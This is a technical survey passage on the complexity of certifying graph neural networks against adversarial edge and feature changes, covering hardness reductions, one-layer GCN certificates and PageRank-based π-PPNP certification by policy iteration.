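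An attack exists exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. If the assignment with every variable false satisfies them, $v$ has class 1 from the start, and as with subset sum, this counts as not robust for class 2. No node has more than one fragile incoming edge, so a local budget of one allows every assignment, and the reduction needs no global budget. The network is fixed, and all features are 0 or 1. Certification is therefore strongly coNP-hard for four-layer networks with sum or max aggregation, even if the attacker can change only one incoming edge per node.

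## Changing node features, and classifiers with a single layer

An attacker may change only the features of a graph's nodes. On the social platform, this means editing profiles instead of making friends. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an author who picks a publication date so that a GNN misclassifies their paper. Certifying a message-passing network against such attacks is as hard as certifying an ordinary feedforward network.

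### A fixed graph gives a feedforward network

For the four accounts A, B, C and D, the first layer starts by adding each account's reputation to those of its friends. With the friendships fixed, this is multiplication by a constant matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} s_A \\ s_B \\ s_C \\ s_D \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_A \\ x_B \\ x_C \\ x_D \end{pmatrix}.$$

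Applying ReLU to $s$ and $-s$ then gives an ordinary layer with four inputs and eight outputs. For any graph, listing the features of all nodes in one long vector likewise turns each message-passing step into a dense layer, as Hojny and colleagues also note. Mean aggregation only replaces the 1s with fixed fractions. Max aggregation needs a few extra ReLUs, because $\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$.

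The resulting network repeats the same few weights at every node, but this does not make certification easier in the worst case, because a graph can consist of a single node. That node has no neighbours, so its layer is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b)$ with an arbitrary matrix $W_1$. Every feedforward ReLU network is therefore a GNN on a one-node graph, so the hardness results for certifying feedforward ReLU networks also apply to GNNs.

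### Making a continuous input act as a bit

Katz, Barrett and colleagues claimed in *Reluplex* (2017) that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks when linear constraints specify the inputs and outputs. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in the proofs of both NP membership and NP-hardness in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues guess an input and run the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and their argument does not show that a suitable input with a short description exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off. Once this pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution with a short description, so whenever a suitable input exists, one with a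 short description does too.

The hardness proof uses 3-SAT. Each variable becomes an input $x$, "not $x$" becomes $1 - x$, and a clause becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - c)$, where $c$ is the sum of its three literals. For bit inputs, this is 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it isn't. But if the inputs can be real numbers, setting every variable to ½ gives $c = \tfrac32$, so every clause gives 0 even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Linear constraints on the input cannot exclude this point without also excluding some bit vectors, so the network has to penalise it.

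Katz and colleagues used the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon - 1)$, which was meant to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$ only for $x$ close to 0 or 1. For $\varepsilon \le \tfrac12$, it lies in that range for every $x$ in $[0,1]$, so it excludes nothing. Sälzer and Lange replace it with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) = |x - \tfrac12|,$$

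which reaches ½ on $[0,1]$ only at the two ends. (Katz and colleagues repaired this part themselves in a 2021 journal version.)

One hidden layer is enough. For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, Sälzer and Lange's network computes

$$y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n |x_i - \tfrac12| - \sum_{j=1}^m \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - c_j(x)).$$

On $[0,1]^n$, this is at most $n/2$, with equality exactly when all inputs are bits and satisfy every clause. Deciding whether the output can be $n/2$ is therefore NP-hard, a result from their conference paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). They also show that, for any choice of one negative and one positive number, verification remains NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases are all zero or one of these two numbers, although that proof uses more layers.

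### The same result for graph neural networks

Robustness asks whether a label can change, not whether an output can hit an exact value. The following derivation, which is original, closes this gap. Take a one-node graph whose node has $n$ features, all equal to ½, and let the attacker move each of them anywhere in $[0,1]$. The network gives the node the scores $(\tfrac12, P(x))$, where

$$P(x) = \frac n2 - y(x) = \sum_i \big(\tfrac12 - |x_i - \tfrac12|\big) + \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - c_j(x)).$$

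The first sum is the total distance of the features from the nearest bits. For the formula ($x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$) and (not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$), some of the values are:

| Features | Distance from bits | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | $P$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½, ½, ½ | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | **1** |
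| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

A satisfying assignment gives $P = 0$ and flips the label. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, $P$ is at least 1 everywhere, because rounding each feature to the nearest bit gives a vector that fails some clause. We can assume this clause contains three different variables. Before rounding, each of its three conditions had a value equal to its variable's distance from the nearest bit. If these distances are $d_1, d_2, d_3$, the clause contributes at least $1 - d_1 - d_2 - d_3$ to $P$, and the first sum contributes at least $d_1 + d_2 + d_3$. An attack therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and certification against feature changes is coNP-complete even on a graph with one node.

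This network grows with the formula. A second original derivation shows that a fixed network is also hard to certify if the graph encodes the instance. It starts from set splitting, the NP-complete problem of colouring elements with two colours so that every set in a list of three-element sets contains both colours. Each element is a node whose feature $x$ starts at ½ and can move within $[0,1]$. Each set is a node with the fixed feature ½. Each element has an edge to every set that contains it, all elements and sets have edges to the target $v$, and a helper node with fixed feature ½ has an edge to every element.

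If $s$ is the sum of the features of a node's incoming neighbours, the first layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(s-2),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12).$$

The second layer gives $v$ a first score of ½. To compute the second score, it takes the first two numbers minus the last two for each neighbour of $v$ and sums the results. The helper sets $s$ to ½ for each element, and the element contributes its distance from the nearest bit. A set contributes 1 if its elements are all 0 or all 1, and 0 for any other combination of bits. By the same rounding argument, the second score can be 0 if a valid colouring exists and is at least 1 otherwise. All the numbers are small, so certification is strongly coNP-hard for this one two-layer network.

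The weights in these proofs are carefully chosen. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, studies whether the hardness depends on their exact values by adding independent random noise to every parameter. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), no exact verifier runs in smoothed polynomial time under this noise unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP. Trained networks could still be easier to verify, because their weights are not random perturbations of a 3-SAT encoding.

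### Counting linear programs

Without ReLUs, the margin is a linear function of the features, which makes a feature attack simple to analyse. The attacker moves each feature to whichever end of its interval lowers the margin. With further linear constraints, such as a limit on the total change, the worst case is the solution of a linear program.

With ReLUs, a verifier needs one linear program for each on/off pattern that it cannot rule out. Suppose the account network has a second layer, with invented weights, that gives account A the following margin of "fake" over "real":

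$$m = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(s_C) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s_D) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_A).$$

The original sums are $s_A = -4$, $s_C = 4$ and $s_D = -6$, so $m = 5$. Three ReLUs have eight patterns. If every reputation can move by up to 1.5, then $s_D$ stays between −9 and −3, so its ReLU is always off. The other two are undecided, because $s_A$ ranges from −8.5 to 0.5 and $s_C$ from −0.5 to 8.5. This leaves four programs:

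| Sign of $s_A$ | Sign of $s_C$ | Margin to minimise | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\le 0$ | $\ge 0$ | $1 + s_C$ | 1 |
| $\le 0$ | $\le 0$ | $1$ | 1 |
| $\ge 0$ | $\ge 0$ | $1 + s_C - 3s_A$ | 5 |
| $\ge 0$ | $\le 0$ | $1 - 3s_A$ | no solution |

The last program has no solution because $s_C - s_A = x_B - x_D$, which is at least 5 for the allowed reputations. The worst margin is 1, so the label is robust. Bounding each ReLU separately would give a margin bound of $1 + 0 - 3 \cdot 0.5 = -0.5$, which doesn't show whether the label is robust. If the reputations can move by only 1, all three ReLUs are decided and one program is enough, but if they can move by 4, none is decided and there are eight programs.

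In general, $u$ undecided ReLUs leave at most $2^u$ programs. Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant. For twenty undecided ReLUs, the bound is about a million programs. A GNN can easily have more than twenty undecided ReLUs, since every node within reach of the target has its own copy of each hidden unit.

Many patterns may be impossible, especially if the attacker controls few features. With two changeable features and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along a line in the plane. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the $2^{100}$ conceivable patterns. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) analyse checking every region for a network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers including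 the output layer, and at most $n$ ReLUs in each hidden layer. The number of regions grows at most like $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, so if the depth and number of inputs are fixed, a verifier can examine them all in polynomial time.

Froese and colleagues also show that the exponent has to grow with $d$. Verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. Under the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT has no subexponential algorithm, verification takes at least $n^{\Omega(d)}$ time for each fixed depth. These lower bounds apply to GNNs through the one-node graph, with $d$ as the number of features that the attacker can change. For a shallow network, an exact check may thus be feasible when the attacker can change two profile fields but not when the attacker can change fifty.

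### Binary features

Many graph datasets have binary features, such as indicators for the words in a document. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gives relaxation-based certificates for this case, with a limit on the number of features flipped. Chen and colleagues also limit the flips, both at each node and in the whole graph.

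If every ReLU is decided in advance, binary features are as easy as continuous ones. Each flip shifts the margin by a fixed amount, so the attacker can keep the most harmful flips allowed at each node and then take the most harmful of these up to the global budget. If some ReLUs are undecided, fixing their signs adds constraints, and with binary features the linear program becomes an integer program. Two ReLUs are enough to make the binary problem hard. Certifying a one-node network that computes $|s_1x_1 + \dots + s_nx_n - t|$ takes two linear programs if the features are continuous, but if they are binary the problem encodes subset sum, as it did with edge deletions. Bounding the number of ReLUs therefore does not make the binary problem easy if the weights can be large.

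The hitting-set graph from the edge attacks also works for feature changes, using small weights. The attacker flips an element node's feature from 0 to 1 instead of linking the source to that node. This removes the need for the source and the first layer. The rest works as before, with $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$ at each set node. Certification is therefore strongly coNP-hard for a fixed two-layer network, and finding an attack is W[2]-hard in the number of flips.

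If the features can take any value from 0 to 1, with a limit on their total change, the same network on the same graph is easy to certify. Its second score is a sum of convex functions, and one linear program finds the minimum without fixing any signs. The continuous attacker is also stronger. For the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, a binary attacker has to flip two features, a total change of 2. A continuous attacker can raise all three features by 0.45, a total change of 1.35, which leaves 0.1 at each set and a sum of 0.3, below the threshold.

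Relaxing binary features to continuous ones does not always make the problem easier. A network that rewards values near 0 and 1, as in the 3-SAT construction, makes it hard again.

### One graph convolution with changing edges

Classifiers with a single message-passing layer can be hard for a different reason when the edges change. Jin, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks*, study a graph convolutional network (GCN), in which each node averages over itself and its neighbours. A weighted sum over all nodes then produces the scores for the whole graph. The margin is

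$$F = \sum_i f_i, \qquad f_i = \alpha_i\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{|N(i)|+1} \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} x_j W\right) u,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the pooling weight of node $i$, $\sigma$ is either the identity or ReLU, and $u$ is the difference between the output weights of the two classes.

Even without a ReLU, dividing by the number of nodes in the average makes the effect of changing one edge depend on the other edges. Account A averages −3, 2 and −3, which gives −4/3. Suppose B had a reputation of 2.5 instead of 5. Unfriending D would raise A's sum by 3 and befriending B would raise it by only 2.5, so sorting by the effect on the sum would put unfriending D first. But unfriending D raises the average to only −0.5, whereas befriending B raises it to −0.375, because the sum is then divided by four instead of two.

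Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the numbers of additions and deletions at a node. The divisor is then known, and for the identity activation, sorting finds the best edges. Repeating this for every split between additions and deletions gives $a_i(k)$, the lowest value of $f_i$ after exactly $k$ changes at node $i$. Dynamic programming then distributes the global budget over the nodes:

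$$S_i(j) = \min_{0 \le k \le \delta} \big\{ S_{i-1}(j-k) + a_i(k) \big\}.$$

Here $S_i(j)$ is the lowest total over the first $i$ nodes after $j$ changes, and $\delta$ is the local budget. A greedy choice is unreliable because a second change can have a larger effect than the first. If a node with feature −10 has two neighbours with feature 10, deleting one lowers the average from 10/3 to 0, and then deleting the other lowers it to −10.

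For ReLU, Jin and colleagues compute $a_i(k)$ by trying all sets of up to $\delta$ changes at each node, which takes roughly $n^\delta$ steps per node. A reduction from hitting set, derived for this report, shows that this running time is hard to avoid. A central node has all the pooling weight, one feature equal to 1 for each set, and an extra feature equal to ½. Each element is a separate node, with −1 for every set that contains it and 0 elsewhere. After the attacker links some elements to the centre, ReLU leaves a positive value for exactly those sets that are not hit. The network compares the sum of these values with the extra feature. Normalisation divides both by the same number, so it does not affect the comparison, and the attack succeeds exactly when the chosen elements hit every set. Finding an attack on a one-layer GCN with ReLU is therefore W[2]-hard in the local budget if the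 number of hidden units can grow.

The dynamic program also works only if the attacker can change each node's neighbour list independently, as in a directed graph. In an undirected graph, a new friendship changes two lists at once. The next table gives the most harmful single change to each of the four accounts' neighbour lists. The accounts have their original reputations, the activation is the identity, and every account has a pooling weight of 1. The attacker wants to lower the total, which starts at ½.

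| Account | Average | Most harmful change to its list | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4/3 | delete C | −3 |
| B | 7/2 | add A | 4/3 |
| C | 4/3 | delete B | −1/2 |
| D | −3 | none | −3 |

The most harmful pair of changes to the lists is adding A to B's list and deleting B from C's, which lowers the total to −3.5. Changing a single undirected edge cannot do both. The most harmful edge to change is A–B, which lowers the total only to −1/12. If the label changes only when the total falls below −1, the label is robust in the undirected graph, but the directed calculation cannot prove this.

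For undirected graphs, Jin and colleagues therefore compute lower bounds. One method penalizes the attacker for changing only one of the two lists, with penalties that cancel if the lists agree. The dynamic program solves this penalized problem exactly. Any choice of penalties gives a valid bound, and the method adjusts them to raise it. The other method first bounds ReLU by linear functions where necessary, then replaces the margin with a convex function that never exceeds it.

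The hardness of the exact undirected problem with the identity activation remains unclear. Jin and colleagues state that no polynomial-time method is available and cite earlier hardness results, but they give no reduction. They also claim without proof that a subproblem of the convex method is NP-hard, which appears to be wrong. The subproblem asks for a set of edges with maximum total weight, with at most $\delta$ edges at each node and at most $\Delta$ overall. To select exactly $k$ edges among $N$ nodes, one can add a dummy node, allow up to $\delta$ parallel edges of weight zero between it and each original node, and require exactly $\delta$ edges at each original node and $N\delta - 2k$ at the dummy. Matching algorithms solve this in polynomial time for each $k$ up to $\Delta$. If a one-layer network used sums instead of averages and had no ReLU, its margin would be linear in the edges,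 and the same algorithm would certify it exactly.

In practice, the bounds of Jin and colleagues were often tight. They tested the bounds on Enzymes, a set of 600 graphs with a median of 32 nodes, for global budgets of up to 20 edges, and attacked the same networks to find labels that were not robust. After robust training, almost no graphs were left undecided with the identity activation, and fewer than 20% with ReLU. The certificates took 0.37 seconds and about one second per graph and class, respectively. However, the local budgets were at most three, and even in that setting about 40% of the nodes had a budget of zero. The networks also classified only about 30% of the graphs correctly, among six classes, so many of the certificates guarantee that a wrong label is stable.

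## Networks based on PageRank with a limit on changes per node

Bojchevski and Günnemann showed in 2019 that classifiers whose scores are a linear function of personalised PageRank can be certified against edge changes in polynomial time if the only limit on the attacker is a local budget at each node. Message-passing networks in general are coNP-hard to certify even with a limit of one change per node. PageRank-based models are easier to certify because they apply all their nonlinear operations before using the edges.

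### PageRank and the π-PPNP model

Personalised PageRank describes a random walk that keeps returning to one node, the target $t$. At each step the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability $\alpha$, and jumps back to $t$ with probability $1-\alpha$. The personalised PageRank $\pi_t(u)$ is the share of time that the walker spends at node $u$ in the long run. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ when following an edge (one divided by the number of $i$'s outgoing edges, or 0 if there is no edge), then the values for target $t$ form row $t$ of the matrix

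$$\Pi = (1-\alpha)(I - \alpha P)^{-1}.$$

Bojchevski and Günnemann set $\alpha = 0.85$, so the walker takes between five and six steps on average before it returns.

Their model, π-PPNP, first runs an ordinary neural network on each node's own features. This gives node $u$ a score $H_{u,c}$ for each class $c$. The final scores of node $t$ are averages of everyone's scores, weighted by personalised PageRank, so the margin between the predicted class $c^*$ and a rival $c$ is

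$$m_t = \sum_u \pi_t(u)\, h_u, \qquad h_u = H_{u,c^*} - H_{u,c}.$$

An attacker who changes only edges cannot affect the numbers $h_u$, so the margin is linear in the PageRank vector, however deep the neural network is. The margin is not linear in the edges, because one new edge can change the walker's visits to every node.

The following example uses $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and four hypothetical accounts on a platform where following is one-way. A positive own score $h$ means the profile looks fake. The attacker controls A and D and may make at most one change at each.

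| Account | Own score $h$ | Follows | Attacker's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | B | follow C, follow D |
| B | 16 | C | none |
| C | −11 | B | none |
| D | −6 | B, C | unfollow B |

A walker who restarts at A spends half its time at A, a third at B and a sixth at C. The margin of "fake" over "real" for A is therefore $\tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac13(16) + \tfrac16(-11) = 2.5$. A's own profile slightly favors "real", but the network labels A "fake" because A follows B.

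### A decision at every node

Multiplying $m = \Pi h$ by $I - \alpha P$ gives an equation for each node's margin in terms of its neighbours' margins:

$$m_v = (1-\alpha)\,h_v + \alpha \cdot \big(\text{average of } m_j \text{ over the nodes } j \text{ that } v \text{ points to}\big).$$

For A, this is $\tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac12(7) = 2.5$, since B has a margin of 7.

This equation turns the attack into a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions under chance. In each state, the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next state. The states are the nodes, an action at $v$ is a choice of $v$'s outgoing edges, and each visit to $v$ adds $h_v$ to a total. A policy fixes one action per state, so it specifies one whole graph that the attacker could build. The attacker wants the policy with the lowest expected total.

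Policy iteration finds it by improving one policy after another. In terms of margins, the algorithm of Bojchevski and Günnemann starts from any allowed graph and repeats these steps:

1. Solve the linear system above for all the margins $m_v$.
2. For each node $v$, take the current average $\lambda_v$ of the margins it points to. Adding an edge from $v$ to $j$ gains $\lambda_v - m_j$, and deleting one gains $m_j - \lambda_v$.
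3. At each node, pick the flips with the largest positive gains, up to the local budget $b_v$. Apply them to the original graph, which undoes any earlier flip that no longer makes the list.
4. Stop if the set of flips is the same as in the previous round.

On the four accounts, this takes three rounds.

| Round | A follows | D follows | $m_A$ | $m_B$ | $m_C$ | $m_D$ | Gain: A adds C | Gain: A adds D | Gain: D drops B |
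|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B, C | 2.5 | 7 | −2 | −1.75 | **9** | 8.75 | **4.5** |
| 2 | B, C | C | 0.25 | 7 | −2 | −4 | 4.5 | **6.5** | **9** |
| 3 | B, D | C | −0.25 | 7 | −2 | −4 | 3.5 | **5.5** | **9** |

In the first round, C looks like the better account for A to follow, because C's margin is slightly lower than D's. But D drops B in the same round, which lowers D's margin to −4, so in the second round A switches from C to D and A's margin falls below zero. The algorithm selects the same flips in the third round, so it stops.

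This is the only one of the six allowed graphs in which A passes as real. If A follows D but D keeps following B, A's margin is 0.31, which is worse for the attacker than if A follows C.

### Why exponentially many choices do no harm

A node with 20 fragile outgoing edges and no limit on changes has about a million possible actions. The algorithm doesn't list them because it scores each edge separately. Scoring edges separately needs some justification, since sorting edges by their effect on the sum could pick the wrong one in the one-layer graph classifiers with averaging.

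Subtracting the current average, $\lambda_v$, removes the difficulty. For any set of neighbours $N'$, the total $\sum_{j \in N'} (\lambda_v - m_j)$ is positive exactly when the average over $N'$ is below $\lambda_v$. Each flip changes this total by its gain, regardless of the other flips, so taking the largest gains maximises the total. If the maximum is zero, no allowed set has an average below $\lambda_v$. Otherwise the selected set does, though its average may not be the lowest possible.

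Improvements at different nodes also never conflict, because every weight in the margin equation is non-negative, so a lower margin at one node cannot raise the margin at another. When no node can lower its average, the graph is optimal for the whole attack. In any other allowed graph, each node would point to a set with an equal or higher average, and following the walk step by step shows that the margin at every node would be equal or higher.

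Csáji, Jungers and Blondel (2009), in *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection*, handle the exponential number of actions differently. They study a website owner who wants to maximise the PageRank of a page by switching some links on or off, without local budgets. Their construction places an extra state, a switch, in the middle of each controllable link. Suppose that a page has $a$ fixed links and $b$ controllable ones, $k$ of which are on. The walker picks one of the $a+b$ links at random. If it reaches a switch that is off, it goes back to the page at no cost and picks again. The probability that it eventually leaves through a particular available link is

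$$\frac{1}{a+b}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{b-k}{a+b}\right)^{i} = \frac{1}{a+k},$$

exactly as if the links that are off did not exist. One decision with $2^b$ options has become $b$ decisions with two options each. A linear program whose size is proportional to the number of pages and controllable links then finds the optimum in polynomial time. Fercoq, Akian and colleagues (2010), in *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization*, also obtain a polynomial-time result, as long as no constraint couples different pages. Their local constraint limits how many links a page has in the end, whereas the local budget of Bojchevski and Günnemann limits how many it changes.

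### How many rounds

Bojchevski and Günnemann claim in the main text that policy iteration finds the optimum in a number of steps "independent of the size of the graph". In the appendix, they prove only that the running time is weakly polynomial, meaning that it may also depend on the number of digits in the input. They add that it depends on the number of fragile edges.

The cited source supports only a bound that grows with the graph. *Policy Iteration is well suited to optimize PageRank* (Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers, 2011) proves that policy iteration needs at most $O(n^2 \log(n\delta)/c)$ rounds for a graph with $n$ nodes, where $\delta$ is the size of the input in bits and $c = 1-\alpha$ is a fixed restart probability. The theorem also concerns the PageRank of a single node and has no limit on changes per node.

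The following original argument covers local budgets for a slightly stronger version of the algorithm. In each round, every node chooses the allowed set with the lowest average. A verifier can find this set by sorting the possible additions and deletions separately and trying every split of the budget between them. By a standard property of policy iteration, each round multiplies the largest distance between a node's current margin and its worst-case margin by at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.85$, 43 rounds reduce this distance to at most a thousandth of its original value on a graph of any size.

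The number of rounds is independent of the graph only for an approximate answer. To guarantee the exact optimum, the distance must be smaller than the smallest difference between two possible margins, which can shrink as the graph grows. The number of digits needed to write this difference down grows only polynomially, so for a fixed $\alpha$ the exact certificate still takes polynomial time.

The bounds appear pessimistic in practice. Hollanders and colleagues generated more than 200 million small random instances without restarts, with three to ten controllable edges, and never needed more rounds than there were controllable edges. They conjecture that the number of rounds is always polynomial in the number of controllable edges, even without restarts, but the best upper bound they could cite for that case is exponential.

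### One run for each pair of classes

The target node affects the margin only as the place where the walker restarts, and the optimal edges are the same for every restart point. The algorithm therefore does not use the target node, and solving the final linear system gives the worst-case margins of all nodes at once. In the example, a single run shows that A's label can change and that B's worst-case margin of "fake" over "real" is 7.

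C and D are labeled "real", so checking them requires a run with the signs of all the scores reversed. The attacker can't affect C, and the attacker's best option for D is to let it keep following B. Both labels are robust, with margins of 2 for C and 1.75 for D.

With $K$ classes, there is one run for each ordered pair of different classes. *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs* (2020) gives the count as $K(K-1)$, which is 42 for seven classes, regardless of the number of nodes. Targets can share these runs only if they all have the same fragile edges and local budgets. If the attacker could not change the target's own edges, for instance, each target would need its own runs.

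Because the method is exact, a negative margin means that the last set of flips is a successful attack. It produces an allowed graph in which the node gets a different label.

The same algorithm certifies two older methods that use no neural network. In label propagation, each labelled node starts with a score of 1 for its class, and every other score is 0. Bojchevski and Günnemann show that the final scores in the standard variant are again $\Pi H$, where $H$ contains these ones and zeros. This method has no trained weights, so changing an edge before the labels spread cannot also affect the scores through training. In feature propagation, PageRank averages the node features $X$, and a linear classifier with weights $W$ then scores the result. Since $(\Pi X)W = \Pi(XW)$, a verifier can use $H = XW$. The weights are trained on the original graph, and the certificate treats them as fixed.

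### Results on citation graphs

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the certificates on three citation graphs, Cora-ML (2,810 nodes after cleaning), Citeseer (2,110) and Pubmed (19,717). The neural network had one hidden layer of 64 units and was trained on 20 labelled nodes per class. The results are averages over five random splits. One attacker could only delete edges, while the other could also add an edge between any two nodes, which gives about 389 million fragile pairs on Pubmed. Neither could delete the edges of a spanning tree, so every node stayed reachable.

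The local budget was $b_v = \max(d_v - 11 + s,\, 0)$, where $d_v$ is the number of edges at $v$ and $s$ is the attack strength. At $s = 10$, the attacker can make as many changes as the node has edges, minus one. At $s = 6$, nodes with five or fewer edges have a budget of zero. Since the cleaned graphs have only 3.5 to 4.5 outgoing edges per node on average, a high share of certified nodes at low strengths is less impressive than it sounds. (A node with no budget can still lose its label because of changes elsewhere.)

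As expected, many more nodes were robust when the attacker could only delete edges. π-PPNP was more robust than label propagation and feature propagation, although feature propagation was about as accurate. Lowering $\alpha$ made π-PPNP considerably more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. The gain in robustness makes sense because a random walk that restarts more often gives less weight to distant nodes and more to the target's own features, which the attacker cannot change here. Nodes were also harder to attack when most of the nodes around them shared their class.

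The worst-case margin can also be used for training because it is exact and linear in the scores $H$. On Citeseer, training against an attacker of strength 10 increased the share of certified nodes at that strength by around 13%. The F1 score, a measure of classification quality, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the loss function.

With 10,000 fragile edges, policy iteration needed a few rounds and finished in seconds on a machine with 20 processor cores. It also took seconds on random graphs with more than 10,000 nodes. Complete evaluations take longer. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023), training a π-PPNP model and certifying it at ten attack strengths took 126.1 minutes on average.

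### Where the method stops working

Policy iteration relies on scores being decoupled from edges. In the 3-SAT graph for message-passing networks, a value that helps the attacker at the node for "$x$" hurts the attacker at the node for "not $x$". A ReLU after the propagation step can create this conflict, while averaging with non-negative weights cannot, so the result does not carry over to message-passing networks.

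The method does not apply even to the original PPNP model. PPNP weights the edge between $i$ and $j$ by the numbers of neighbours at both ends, so changing the edges at one node changes the weights at others. Bojchevski and Günnemann introduced π-PPNP to avoid this and report that it predicts about as well as PPNP.

The nodes also have to choose their edges independently. Csáji and colleagues show that the problem becomes NP-complete if some pairs of links exclude each other. In their reduction from 3-SAT, every clause is a page with a link to itself and one controllable link to the target for each of its three conditions. Links for contradictory conditions, such as "$x$" and "not $x$", exclude each other even if they start from different pages. If the formula is unsatisfiable, some clause page has no link to the target and traps the walker until it restarts, which lowers the target's PageRank.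 The proof uses a restart probability that shrinks with the number of clauses, and Csáji and colleagues leave open whether the problem is also hard when that probability is fixed. A limit on the total number of changes also makes the nodes' choices depend on each other, and makes the problem NP-hard.

With undirected edges, one node's changes also limit another's, as in the one-layer graph classifiers. Suppose D has to follow A back if A follows D, and that this uses up D's only change. D can then no longer drop B, and A's margin after linking to D is $5/23 \approx 0.22$. Following C instead gives 0.25, so A's label is now robust. The directed algorithm still returns −0.25, because it lets A follow D while D uses its change to drop B.

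This error can only make the certificate too cautious, because every undirected attack is also a directed attack with the same local budgets. A positive directed margin therefore proves robustness in the undirected graph too, but a negative one may not correspond to any undirected attack. This caveat probably applies to the citation experiments if their links are treated as undirected. Pubmed's edge count doubles exactly during cleaning, from 44,324 to 88,648, although no nodes are removed. This suggests that each link became two directed edges that the attacker could change separately.

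The undirected problem is easy without restarts. Csáji and colleagues point out that a node's PageRank is then proportional to its number of edges, so keeping every controllable edge at that node and deleting the other controllable ones maximises it. But a classifier without restarts would give every node the same label, since the walker's long-run position would not depend on where it started. The complexity of exact certification appears to be open for personalised PageRank on undirected graphs with local budgets.

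Later work has mostly reused the tractable case and kept its conditions. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* allows different costs for adding and deleting edges. It also gives a lower bound for undirected graphs, but for the one-layer graph classifiers of Jin and colleagues rather than for π-PPNP. *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness* (2023) uses the same worst-case margin to measure how much it helps to protect parts of a graph. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, build on PageRank-based models to verify explanations of predictions.

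## Networks based on PageRank with a limit on total changes

If the attacker also has a global budget, certifying π-PPNP becomes coNP-complete. With local budgets alone, the attacker can choose the best edges at each node without reducing the changes available at other nodes, which policy iteration relies on. Under a global budget, each change at one node leaves fewer for the others.

The four accounts from the local-budget example show the effect. A follows B and can start following C or D. D follows B and C and can drop B. Suppose the attacker may now make only one change in total.

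| Change | Margin of A ("fake" over "real") | Margin of D |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | −1.75 |
| A follows C | **0.25** | −1.75 |
| A follows D | 0.31 | −1.75 |
| D drops B | 2.5 | **−4** |

No single change makes A pass as real, so A's label is robust for a global budget of one. The best change now depends on the target node. A's margin falls furthest if A follows C, while D's falls furthest if D drops B. A single run therefore no longer works for every target. The effect of a change also depends on which other changes the budget allows. If D drops B, A's margin stays the same unless A also follows D, in which case it falls by another 0.56.

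Policy iteration still settles some cases. A label that is robust under the local budgets alone is also robust when a global budget is added. If the flips that the algorithm selects fit within the global budget, they remain the best attack, as they do here for a budget of two.

### Link building

The hardness result comes from research on search engines. *Link Building* (Olsen, 2009) considers a website owner who can obtain new links to a page $p$ from $k$ other pages and wants to choose the pages that raise $p$'s PageRank most. It uses ordinary PageRank, in which the walker restarts at a page chosen uniformly at random.

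Links from the most popular pages do not always raise a page's PageRank the most. In an example by Olsen, pages 2 to 7 form a ring, with each page linking to the next and page 7 linking back to page 2. Page 2 also links to page 1, and pages 1 and 8 link to each other. For $\alpha = 0.85$, page 1 has a PageRank of 0.272, and its owner wants links from two more pages. Besides page 2, the most popular pages in the ring are 6 and 7. Links from them raise page 1's PageRank to 0.367, while links from pages 4 and 6 raise it to 0.375.

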